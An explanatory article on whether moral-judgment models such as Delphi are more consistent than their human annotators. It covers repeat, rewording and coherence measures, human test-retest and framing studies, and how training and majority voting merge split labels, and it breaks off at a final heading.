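# Whether Models Trained on Human Moral Judgments Are More Consistent Than Their Annotators

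## What it would mean to be more consistent than one's annotators

Research on machine moral judgment tries to build programs that take a description of what a person did and return a verdict such as "rude", "wrong" or "fine". Most of these programs learn from people. Annotators, often crowdworkers paid by the task, judge short descriptions, and a model learns to predict the verdict on descriptions outside its training set. Annotators disagree with one another about many moral cases, and some give a different verdict when they see the same case again. A model that learns from them might contradict itself less than they do, about as much, or in different ways. Which of these is true depends a good deal on what "consistent" means.

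### One phone call, judged several times

Suppose an annotator reads that someone ignored a friend's phone call, and judges it rude. Two weeks later she reads the same sentence and judges it fine, so she has disagreed with herself.

Suppose two annotators read the sentence on the same afternoon, and one calls it rude and the other calls it fine. Neither has reversed a judgment. They may disagree about what friends owe each other, or they may have pictured different friends. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" for such splits, because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold.

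A model makes a third comparison possible. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a model they trained directly on crowdsourced moral judgments, and its verdict on ignoring a friend's call is "It's rude". Any model that always outputs its most probable answer will return the same verdict to the same sentence forever. That steadiness is a matter of settings, and a person cannot buy it so cheaply. It is more informative to change the sentence to "not picking up when a friend rings" and see whether the verdict survives. (Delphi's verdict turns to "It's okay" if the call comes during working hours, but there the facts have changed, and a change of verdict may be just what good judgment requires.)

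Consistency covers several distinct properties. One is repeat stability, which means giving the same answer when the identical question is asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested it by asking people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney, shuffling the layout so that they would be less likely to recognise a repeat. They give the example of a doctor who puts equity before efficiency in allocating resources one day and says the opposite the next, though nothing relevant has changed. Someone designing a policy or an AI system around the doctor's values would not know which answer to use. Most surveys that collect moral preferences for AI ask each question only once, so their designers cannot tell whether the answers are stable.

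Rewording stability means giving the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, give the example of asking "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and then asking the same question with "In your view" at the front. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) scores this in the simplest way, by giving the model both wordings and checking whether its yes-or-no verdicts match. That test had only ten pairs, so a single flip lowered a model's score by ten percentage points. Someone still has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. Moore and colleagues read 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and rejected three, including one that changed a question about whether government *should* provide a path to citizenship into one about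 whether doing so is government's *responsibility*.

Logical coherence is the most demanding of these properties. It means giving answers to related questions that can all be true together. For example, someone who answers yes to "Do you approve of ignoring a friend's call?" has to answer no to "Do you oppose it?" Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked a model three questions about each moral scenario, translated the free-form answers into formal statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. Some related questions can be answered differently without contradiction. As Moore and colleagues point out, a person can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it legal, so different answers to those two questions don't show incoherence.

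A model can score well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. A program that answered "yes" to every question would score perfectly when questions were repeated or reworded, but it would also agree both that an act is right and that it is wrong.

### From scenario to label, and why accuracy is a different thing

To build a moral dataset, researchers write scenarios or gather them from existing text. Several annotators judge each scenario, and the researchers merge their judgments into an aggregated label, usually by majority vote. If three of five annotators judge that ignoring a phone call is rude, the researchers label it "rude" and discard the other two judgments. They train the model on most of the labelled scenarios and hold out the rest as a test. The model's accuracy is the share of held-out scenarios on which its output matches the label. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman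 Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes this single "gold" label as the standard approach, and calls it a great oversimplification given how often people disagree.

Accuracy measures how often a model agrees with people's merged verdicts, not how consistent its own verdicts are. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matches 92.8% of its held-out labels. A model could have that accuracy both on a set of cases and on a rewording of every case, with the same two possible labels throughout. It would then err on 7.2% of cases each time. Its verdicts would never change between wordings if the errors fell on the same cases, but would change on 14.4% of cases if the errors never overlapped, even though its accuracy would be the same.

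The labels can also contradict each other. One panel of annotators may have judged "ignoring a friend's call" and another "not picking up when a friend rings", with opposite majorities. A model that reproduces both labels is scored as fully accurate even though its verdict changes with the wording. If a model instead gives both phrasings the same verdict, it is more consistent than its data but is marked wrong on one of them.

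### Which humans to compare with

A model's consistency could be compared with how often a single annotator gives the same judgment on another occasion, how often different annotators agree with each other, or how often the majority label matches the one a new panel would have produced. These measures can give very different numbers for the same people.

Suppose seven in ten potential annotators think that ignoring the call is rude, three in ten think it fine, and each gives the same answer every time, so their rate of disagreement with themselves is 0%. Two annotators picked at random disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Two separate panels of five, each voting by majority, choose different labels about 27% of the time. A model that changes its verdict on one repeat in ten looks far more consistent than "humans" if the comparison is with disagreement between annotators, more consistent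 if it is with disagreement between majority labels, and less consistent if it is with any individual annotator.

A fair test of whether a model is more consistent than its annotators compares its agreement with itself to each annotator's agreement with herself, on the same questions and with the same kind of repetition or rewording. Comparing the model's self-agreement with the agreement *between* annotators counts honest differences of opinion as human inconsistency, which favors the model. A more practical question is whether the model gives steadier verdicts than the majority labels of newly convened panels. This standard is harder to meet than agreement between individuals, because pooling removes much of the variation between them. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured this effect in a non-moral task, rating how similar two words are. The reliability of one person's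 ratings was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of the average of thirteen people's ratings was 0.95. Researchers who train on pooled labels and report only the lower figure understate how dependable their data are. A formula converts one figure to the other for averages, but Wong and Paritosh know of no standard coefficient for majority votes, the usual way to pool moral labels.

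Agreement between annotators is not a hard limit on how well a model can perform, though researchers often treat it as one. A model that has learned the annotators' pooled verdict can match the majority more often than a typical annotator does. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, cites work that warns against treating agreement as a limit.

Little data exists for the fair comparison. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported asking the same annotator to label an item twice, more than half of them about machine translation. They argue that researchers should measure both how often annotators agree with one another and how often each repeats their own labels. If annotators disagree with one another but are each consistent, the labels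 probably reflect real differences in perspective. If they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or hard, or the work was careless. The scheme is sensible, but their own small experiment did not support it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories had no significant relation to the agreement figures.

### The measures

Boerstler and colleagues define response stability, written *p* here, as the share of a respondent's answers that match that respondent's most frequent answer. Someone who is asked the same question ten times and picks the same patient eight times has a *p* of 80%. With two options, *p* cannot fall below 50%, and a person who answered ten times by tossing a coin would average about 62%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

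Other studies ask twice and count how often the two answers differ. To convert, assume that the two askings are independent. The answers differ if the usual answer comes first and the unusual one second, with probability *p*(1−*p*), or the other way round, with the same probability. The total is 2*p*(1−*p*). Some studies run a model three times and count every case where the three verdicts are not unanimous, which for two options comes to 3*p*(1−*p*). The same respondent therefore looks quite different depending on the design:

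| Response stability *p* | One answer differs from the usual one | Two askings differ | Three askings not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The conversion works for one respondent on one question. Applied to a group average, it somewhat overestimates disagreement. If half a group has a *p* of 100% and half a *p* of 80%, the average of 90% gives 18% disagreement, while the true figure is 16%. People who remember their earlier answer also look more consistent than they are, because their answers are not independent.

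A flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a change that should not matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They took each model's most frequent verdict over three runs as its reference, edited the story, and counted a flip when the new verdict differed. Some flips would have happened without any edit. A model that changes its verdict on 8% of plain repeats and 8% of reworded cases has shown no sensitivity to wording, so a flip rate means little until one subtracts, or at least reports, the rate of change on plain repeats, called the "noise floor". Both rates should also be measured the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, which is a stricter test than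 comparing one new verdict with the reference. Chance alone would therefore produce a flip rate below that floor, so a flip rate at or below it may still include some effect of the edit.

Lopsided answers also inflate raw agreement. Two annotators who each call 90% of scenarios wrong at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James gives the formula as κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. The random pair scores 0, and a pair with the same habits who agreed on 90% of scenarios would score only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same correction using observed and expected disagreement, 1 − D_o/D_e, and can handle many annotators and missing answers. For a model that calls everything wrong, kappa is zero divided by zero, which seems right because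 the model's perfect agreement with itself is no evidence of judgment.

Moore and colleagues use a finer measure, the distance between the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers under each wording. It detects shifts that don't change the verdict, but it treats people and models unequally because a person gives only a plain answer. If a model's probability of answering "support" falls from 55% to 45%, its verdict changes but the measure records only a small difference, while a person who switches from "support" to "oppose" is recorded as having completely reversed.

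### Whose judgments the model learned

A moral classifier is a model trained directly on labelled moral judgments to output verdicts. The best known is Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million judgments. Its annotators are an identifiable group, so in principle someone could ask them the same questions again and compare their consistency with the model's.

General language models have no such group. They learn from enormous amounts of web text, and post-training then turns them into assistants. Nokhiz and colleagues mention the two main methods of post-training, which are feedback from human raters on the model's answers and training guided by written principles. A rater who preferred one reply to another may have been judging its tone or helpfulness rather than making a moral judgment. Studies of these models therefore use survey participants as stand-ins for annotators. Moore and colleagues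 recruited 165 participants and gave some of them every paraphrase of a question and others several related questions on a topic. The researchers scored each person against their own answers, which is the right comparison. Because the participants did not train the models, such a study can show that a model is steadier than people but not that learning from people's labels made it so.

A test of either kind of model can have three outcomes. The model may copy human inconsistency, most plausibly where the cause is a bias that most annotators share, since averaging their labels does not remove it. A framing effect, in which judgments change with the description of a case even though the facts stay the same, could pass into the labels this way. The model may reduce the inconsistency, most plausibly where the cause is noise, which is variation from one occasion to the next that averages out over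 many labels. Or it may add inconsistency that the annotators did not have, for instance by tending to answer "yes" however the question is put. A single model can do all three on different tests. For example, it may give the same answer to a hundred repeats of the question about the phone call, then reverse its judgment when the question contains a "not".

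## How consistent the annotators are

People give the same answers to easy moral cases week after week, but many change their answers to hard ones within days. They still change them less often than if they were answering at random. Changing how a case is described, or which case comes before it, shifts their judgments further.

### The same question again

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies of the kidney question. Each of the ten sessions presented 60 pairs of fictional patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session (twice per session in the second study). The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out. The results come from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who answered at least half the questions.

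In the second study, response stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the hard pairs, so on hard pairs people departed from their usual choice about one time in seven or eight. In the first study, which described patients by fewer features, only one of the supposedly hard pairs really split the participants, and stability on that pair was 89.7%. Individuals varied widely. On a single hard pair, some people always chose the same patient and others chose each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

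Response times suggest that the inconsistent answers were not careless. On one hard pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The second study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time, so they seldom noticed a wrong click.

A better explanation is that the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. They added up the weighted features to score each patient's priority, then measured the gap between the two patients' scores. Choices were less stable when the gap was smaller, with a correlation of 0.43 across the hard pairs. The method itself produces part of this correlation, because the repeated answers were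 also used to estimate the weights, and answering a pair both ways pulls its two scores together. Still, the explanation fits the slow responses and the near-perfect stability on easy pairs.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used a seven-point scale instead of a forced choice like the kidney pairs, which let them distinguish a reversed verdict from a change in strength. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six sacrificial dilemmas, which are stories in which a character can save several people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the character should do it, from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed.

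On average, 49% of ratings changed. Fourteen percent of all ratings crossed the midpoint, so that "should" became "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto the midpoint or off it, and the remaining 24% changed only in strength. The reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart. They were least common (8%) in the dilemma where a surgeon could kill a patient to use the organs, and most common (20%) in the one where someone could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. Just over half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, usually on only one or two, so the reversals did not come from a small group of erratic people.

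Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, so they might exaggerate how unstable moral judgment is. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, checked this against a panel of 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the area of morality, 13–20% reversed their rating of a statement over two and a half years, and 10–15% did so over the following year. The dilemmas had produced reversals at about the same rate in a week. The two datasets differed in people and materials, but the similar rates are odd if most reversals happen because people reflect and change their minds, since those changes should accumulate over time.

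### Steady people who disagree

One of the hard kidney pairs shows how much people's disagreement with themselves can differ from their disagreement with each other. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours and is obese. Participants gave the kidney to A 52.9% of the time and to B 47.1%.

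Most participants had a preferred answer, even though the overall split was close to what coin-tossing would produce. Their response stability averaged 86.4%, while someone who answered by coin toss all 20 times would average about 59%. If every participant chose their preferred answer 86.4% of the time, 54% of them must have preferred A and 46% B to produce the overall split.

The chance that one person gives two different answers can be calculated from the average stability and its spread. If everyone had the average stability, the chance would be 2 × 0.864 × 0.136, or 23.5%. Subtracting twice the variance between people (2 × 0.144²) accounts for their differences in stability and leaves about 19%. Two different people give different answers half the time. The table repeats this calculation for all three hard pairs and adds how often two separate panels of five, voting by majority, would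 disagree.

| Share choosing the more popular patient | Average response stability | One person, asked twice, differs | Two people differ | Two panels of five differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.9% | 86.4% | 19% | 50% | 49% |
| 63.2% | 85.8% | 20% | 47% | 39% |
| 71.9% | 87.9% | 17% | 40% | 24% |

On every one of these pairs, a typical individual is more consistent than the majority vote of five people. Pooling votes improves consistency when most people lean the same way, but does almost nothing when they are evenly split. If a dataset builder collected five labels for the first pair, a second panel would reverse the majority about half the time, even though few people on either panel were unsure of their own view.

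Agreement between annotators in a moral dataset does not show whether each annotator would give the same judgment again. Scruples, a collection of anecdotes and dilemmas about people's conduct, and Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social rules, include several people's judgments on at least some of their items. These judgments show which items people disagree about, but a three-to-two vote can come from five people with firm views or from five people guessing.

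A second analysis by Boerstler and colleagues seems to narrow the gap between how often people disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with each other. The researchers trained a small model on each participant's answers in each session and had it choose between the patients in all 5.76 million possible pairs. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers call the small difference surprising, but the comparison is uneven. Each same-person model was trained on a single session, while the models of different people were trained on all of a person's sessions and so had less estimation error. When the researchers trained single-session models on answers generated from a fixed rule, those models agreed with one another on only 88.6% of pairs. More than half of the apparent self-disagreement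 would therefore appear even for someone who followed that rule perfectly.

### Mistake, tie or change of mind

Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without changing their opinion, so a changed answer is not necessarily a fault. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility, and their study cannot rule it out because participants had to pick one patient. They add that the patients are not indifferent even if the person choosing is. Indifference explains less of the inconsistency in the sacrificial dilemmas, where undecided people could choose the midpoint. Someone whose answer moved three or four points across the midpoint did not report being undecided either time.

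Reconsideration is the more respectable explanation for these changes. People should change their minds when they meet a good argument, and a test that penalized them for it would measure stubbornness. To find out how much of the change came from reconsideration, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. They reasoned that a change of mind based on reasons should last. But people who had reversed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again, which returned them to their original side.

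They conclude that the changes did not generally persist, but the odds don't support a claim that strong. Only 12% of all verdicts reversed between the second and third rounds. Together with the fivefold odds, this implies that roughly a third of the people who had reversed once went back. If the answers were pure noise, half would have gone back. Among people whose first two answers differ, yes-then-no is as likely as no-then-yes when the answers are independent, so the third answer is equally likely to match either one. If the reversals were lasting changes of mind, almost nobody would have gone back. The data fall between these two patterns, closer to noise.

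Rehren's earlier analysis of the same experiment suggests a similar mixture of noise and real change. If each rating were a fixed opinion plus fresh noise, a one-point move in one interval would be followed, on average, by a half-point move the other way in the next. If every move were a lasting change, there would be no such tendency. Rehren's estimate for the dilemmas was 0.39 points the other way, so on this simple model noise accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variation in people's moves. For the general moral statements, with years between the rounds, the estimate was 0.32, which leaves more room for real change.

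The participants' own accounts agree fairly well with this. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and those people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. A questionnaire on open-minded thinking did not predict who would reverse. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that this evidence is not decisive, since people are poor at identifying the causes of their own judgments. They also allow that some of the noise may come from the survey itself, if participants do not take such stories as seriously as they would a real decision. In that case, people's real moral decisions may be more consistent than their survey answers, but a model trained on those answers would still be trained on the noise.

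### Other words, other order

The experiments described so far kept the question the same. The best-known test of whether wording changes people's answers is the disease problem of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which an outbreak is expected to kill 600 people. Participants choose between a program that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. 72% preferred the certain option when it was worded as "200 people will be saved", but only 22% did when it was worded as "400 people will die".

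The disease problem is famous partly because its effect is so large. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. Where separate groups saw the two versions, the effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.50 (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers). But small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and many published results only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for this reduced *d* to 0.22. If opinion follows a bell curve and starts out evenly divided, an effect of 0.50 moves the share of people giving a verdict by about 20 percentage points, and 0.22 moves it by about 9.

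These figures compare groups, so they cannot show how many individuals would reverse their verdicts. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, proposed treating the difference between groups as that number. In one of her examples, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. 88% of participants rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger when they judged the stranger case first, and 66% did when they judged the friend case first. She infers a 22% chance that any one person's verdict depended on the order, and thinks that figures of this size leave moral intuitions fairly reliable.

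McDonald and colleagues reject the inference, and simple arithmetic supports them. A net change of 22 points requires at least 22% of people to change their verdict, but with these percentages the share could be as high as 46%, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Measuring the actual share requires showing both versions to the same people.

Few researchers have tested the same people under different frames. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that did, and 86 that compared separate groups. The pooled within-person effect was 0.67, but it can't be compared directly with the 0.50 because it is divided by the spread of individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about three people in four moved at least slightly in the direction of the frame, before any correction for missing studies. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*,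 tested four types of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

Asking people to compare two acts instead of rating each one separately can reverse their moral judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who judged each act separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When people judged the two side by side, they ranked them the other way round. The reversal appeared within the same people as well as between groups. This matters for moral datasets because some collect ratings of single acts and others collect choices between two. The choice of moral word matters less. *It's not right but it's permitted* describes the differences between terms as subtle, and "wrong" and "not permitted" don't quite mean the same thing anyway.

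Framing often changes how strongly someone holds a judgment without changing the verdict. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that this is still a problem for moral philosophers, even if verdicts are fairly stable. Whether it matters for a dataset depends on the label, because a five-point label records a change from "very bad" to "slightly bad" and a yes-or-no label doesn't.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order in which moral cases appeared affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected comparison groups. Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people. In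 one, someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other, someone can push a hiker into its path.

On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, an effect size of 0.62. This moved the average from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side. The average for pushing the hiker hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. People seem to apply their verdict on the push to the switch. They gave the two acts the same rating 24% of the time when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

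Philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of the other academics. In the disease problem and a similar story about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems were no more consistent. In the 2012 study, order had also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, but the second study did not reproduce this for the main principle it tested.

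Some theorists deny that the disease problem shows any inconsistency. "200 people will be saved" may suggest *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400. The two versions would then describe different prospects, and a sensible person could answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if this were so, the wording should have the same effect wherever it appears. But when participants read a second story with the opposite wording, their choices moved closer to an even split, as though some were trying to be consistent with their first answer. If so, experiments that show both versions in one sitting tend to underestimate how much wording matters to people who see only one.

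Order effects largely average out when each annotator sees the items in a different random order, because the effects differ from person to person. But if everyone sees the same order, or the same loaded description, the effect becomes a shared bias.

### People whom nobody asked twice

None of these participants labelled the data behind a well-known moral classifier. Dataset builders seldom give annotators the same item twice, so the baseline for models has to come from studies of other people, who answered different questions. The two main studies that repeated questions used life-and-death choices designed to be difficult. Everyday items, such as ignoring a friend's phone call, may be more like the easy kidney pairs, where people hardly ever changed their answer. If so, we should expect annotators to reverse their answers less than 14% of the time.

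The samples probably err in the opposite direction. Boerstler and colleagues kept only participants who answered at least 300 questions, and discarded sessions with a failed attention check. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded 67 of their 461 recruits for failing such a check in the first round, and 68 of the 356 who returned for the second. A labelling project with looser checks would keep some of these people's answers. How far the two errors offset each other is unknown, but a project could easily measure its own annotators' consistency by repeating a few items to each of them a week later, and could publish both answers.

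## How training turns contradictory labels into one answer

A training set can contain several answers to the same moral question, but a moral classifier usually outputs one. During training, the loss function pulls the model's predictions toward the average of the labels. The classifier then outputs the label it rates most likely. Together these steps amount to a vote among the annotators, and no step of training determines which annotator was right.

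### From labels to a probability

Suppose ten annotators read that someone ignored a friend's phone call. Seven label it "rude" and three label it "fine", and researchers train a model on all ten labels. Given the description, the model assigns a probability to "rude" and to "fine". A loss function measures how badly those probabilities fit each annotator's label. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label. If the model gives "rude" a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11 for each "rude" label and 2.30 for each "fine" label. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, to reduce the average loss.

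Let *q* be the share of annotators who chose "rude" and *m* the model's probability of "rude". The average penalty is

−*q* ln *m* − (1−*q*) ln(1−*m*)

and its slope is (*m*−*q*) / (*m*(1−*m*)). The slope is negative when *m* is below *q* and positive when *m* is above it, so the penalty is lowest when the model's probability equals the annotators' share. With seven "rude" labels in ten, the average penalty is 0.61 at a probability of 70%, 0.69 at 50%, 0.76 at 90% and 1.39 at 99%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the general result. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, cross-entropy training produces the exact average of the labellers' own tendencies.

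The formula does not depend on who gave each label, so it gives 70% whether all ten annotators would each say "rude" seven times in ten, or seven would always say it and three never would.

Many projects merge the annotators' labels before training, which changes what the model learns to predict. If 70% of potential annotators would choose "rude", a panel of five has a "rude" majority 84% of the time. A model trained on the majority labels of many such cases therefore moves toward a probability of 84% for "rude". This is higher than the share of people who would choose that label, even though nobody has given a new reason to think the act is rude.

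### From a probability to a verdict

A setting called temperature controls how a model turns its probabilities into an output. At a temperature of 1, the model picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a model that has learned the 70% share answers "rude" seven times in ten. Two of its answers to the same question differ 42% of the time, as often as two randomly chosen annotators disagree. The model would contradict itself this often even if every annotator always repeated their own answer, because it in effect imitates a new annotator each time.

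Lowering the temperature reduces this disagreement. In most language models, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the chance of "rude" from 70% to 84% and cuts the chance that two answers disagree to 26%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always outputs the more likely label. If there are two labels and the model's probabilities match the annotators' shares, this is the label that more than half of the annotators chose. Zhang and colleagues prove this connection for any number of possible answers, although with more than two, the most common answer may have less than half of the votes.

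The model's verdict does not show how closely the annotators were split. A case that divides them 53 to 47 gets as firm an answer as one on which 99% agree. The model's probabilities still reflect the difference, and a developer could display them.

### What a vote does to two crowds

Take a case on which all annotators lean the same way, each choosing "rude" 86% of the time, and assume that all answers are independent. One person who judges the case twice gives different answers 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. A panel of five has a "rude" majority when at least three members choose "rude", and the probability of that is

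10 × 0.86³ × 0.14² + 5 × 0.86⁴ × 0.14 + 0.86⁵ = 97.8%.

Two separate panels therefore reach opposite majorities about 4% of the time (2 × 0.978 × 0.022). The five members' wavering mostly cancels out, so a model that learns the majority verdict is much more consistent than any one member.

Now keep the annotators just as steady but divide them. Each sticks to a preferred answer 86% of the time, but 54% prefer "rude" and 46% prefer "fine", so a randomly chosen label is "rude" about 53% of the time. One person's two answers still differ 24% of the time. Two panels of five disagree about 49% of the time, as on the most evenly divided of the kidney pairs, and that is twice as often as one person disagrees with themselves. Larger panels help only slowly:

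| People on each panel | Two panels disagree if everyone leans 86% one way | Two panels disagree if the crowd splits 53 to 47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 50% |
| 5 | 4% | 49% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 101 | almost never | 40% |
| 1,001 | almost never | 6% |

The divided crowd needs panels of more than 300 people before their majorities are as repeatable as one person's answers.

Repeating a question to the finished model doesn't reveal this instability. A model trained on the first panel's labels that always outputs the more likely label gives the same verdict every time. So does a model trained on the second panel's labels, but on a case like this the two verdicts are opposite about half the time. The verdict depends on which panel labeled the training data, so someone who uses only one model gets the same answer each time, and that answer could change only when the developer collects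 fresh labels and trains a replacement.

### Several models of one person

The same thing happens when all the labels come from one person. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the kidney study, with 1,410 participants. The results come from the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session again had 60 comparisons, six of them repeated, and eight features described each patient, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time. Departures were more common when choices were close and answers were slow, as in the smaller study, and also when participants took more features into account.

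The researchers then trained a separate logistic model on each participant's answers from each session. A logistic model adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The researchers compared each person's models on 10,000 random pairs and corrected the agreement for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does. Agreement tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Single-session models differ somewhat even for someone who follows a fixed rule, but those differences should not grow with the time between sessions, so the decline suggests that some people's priorities changed.

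Participants with steady answers relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a designer would want to ignore the change. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone and need to ask for their reasons.

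To measure the effect on prediction, they compared 153 people whose answers and session models were both relatively unstable with 147 people who were stable in both respects. Models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 16 points for a neural network trained on each person separately and 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained further on everyone's answers together. Despite its smaller gap, GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group. It had learned what people tended to choose overall, which did not predict any one person's choices well.

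Some of the higher error was unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a perfect model of their usual answers will be wrong 20% of the time, because the test answers themselves vary. But noise alone would keep the error rate constant over time, and the unstable group's error rose as more questions separated the test from the training session. The rise was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. These models stayed consistent with views that the people they were trained on had partly abandoned.

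### Similar cases and stray labels

A separate vote on each description in a moral dataset would usually involve only a handful of labels. A neural network also learns from labels on similar descriptions, because the same parameters process every description. When a label for "ignoring a friend's call" changes those parameters, it also changes the output for "not picking up when a friend rings", to the extent that the network represents the two descriptions alike.

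Suppose ten such descriptions have one label each, eight "rude" and two "fine". If the network represents all ten almost identically, it cannot give them very different probabilities. Loss is then lowest when the probability of "rude" is near 80% for all of them, so the model outputs "rude" ten times. Even for the crowd that splits 53 to 47, pooling five labels from each of 65 similar descriptions, 325 in total, could make the verdict about as repeatable as one person's.

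A large network can instead fit each stray label individually. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong total. By step 4,000 of training, the start of the network's answer was correct for almost all of the mislabelled sums, even though it had been trained only on wrong totals for them. After about step 5,000, it started to reproduce the wrong totals. By the end of training, it had memorized nearly all of them and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

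On mislabelled sums, Du and colleagues could still read the correct first digit from a middle layer of the network about half the time, and the memorized digit took over mainly in the last layer. They connect this to earlier findings that small changes to an input easily disrupt memorized answers. When that happens, the network outputs the answer it had computed.

If moral classifiers work the same way, memorization would damage rewording stability while leaving repeat stability intact. A classifier would give the stray verdict on the exact training sentence and the pooled verdict on a paraphrase. This is an extrapolation from addition, which has a clean rule, and from an experiment whose errors were random and rare. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2%, 5% and 10% wrong labels, but note that a network eventually stops learning the rule as the share rises. People's answers to hard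 moral cases can be noisier than those labels.

Stopping training before a network memorizes its labels can also stop it before it learns to generalize. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted all their training labels early, the wrong ones faster than the right ones, and learned to solve new arithmetic problems only much later. Keeping every annotator's label is safer. A network can memorize one stray label for a sentence, but when the same sentence is labeled both "rude" and "fine", the best it can do is predict the share of annotators who chose each.

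### Clinicians and chess players

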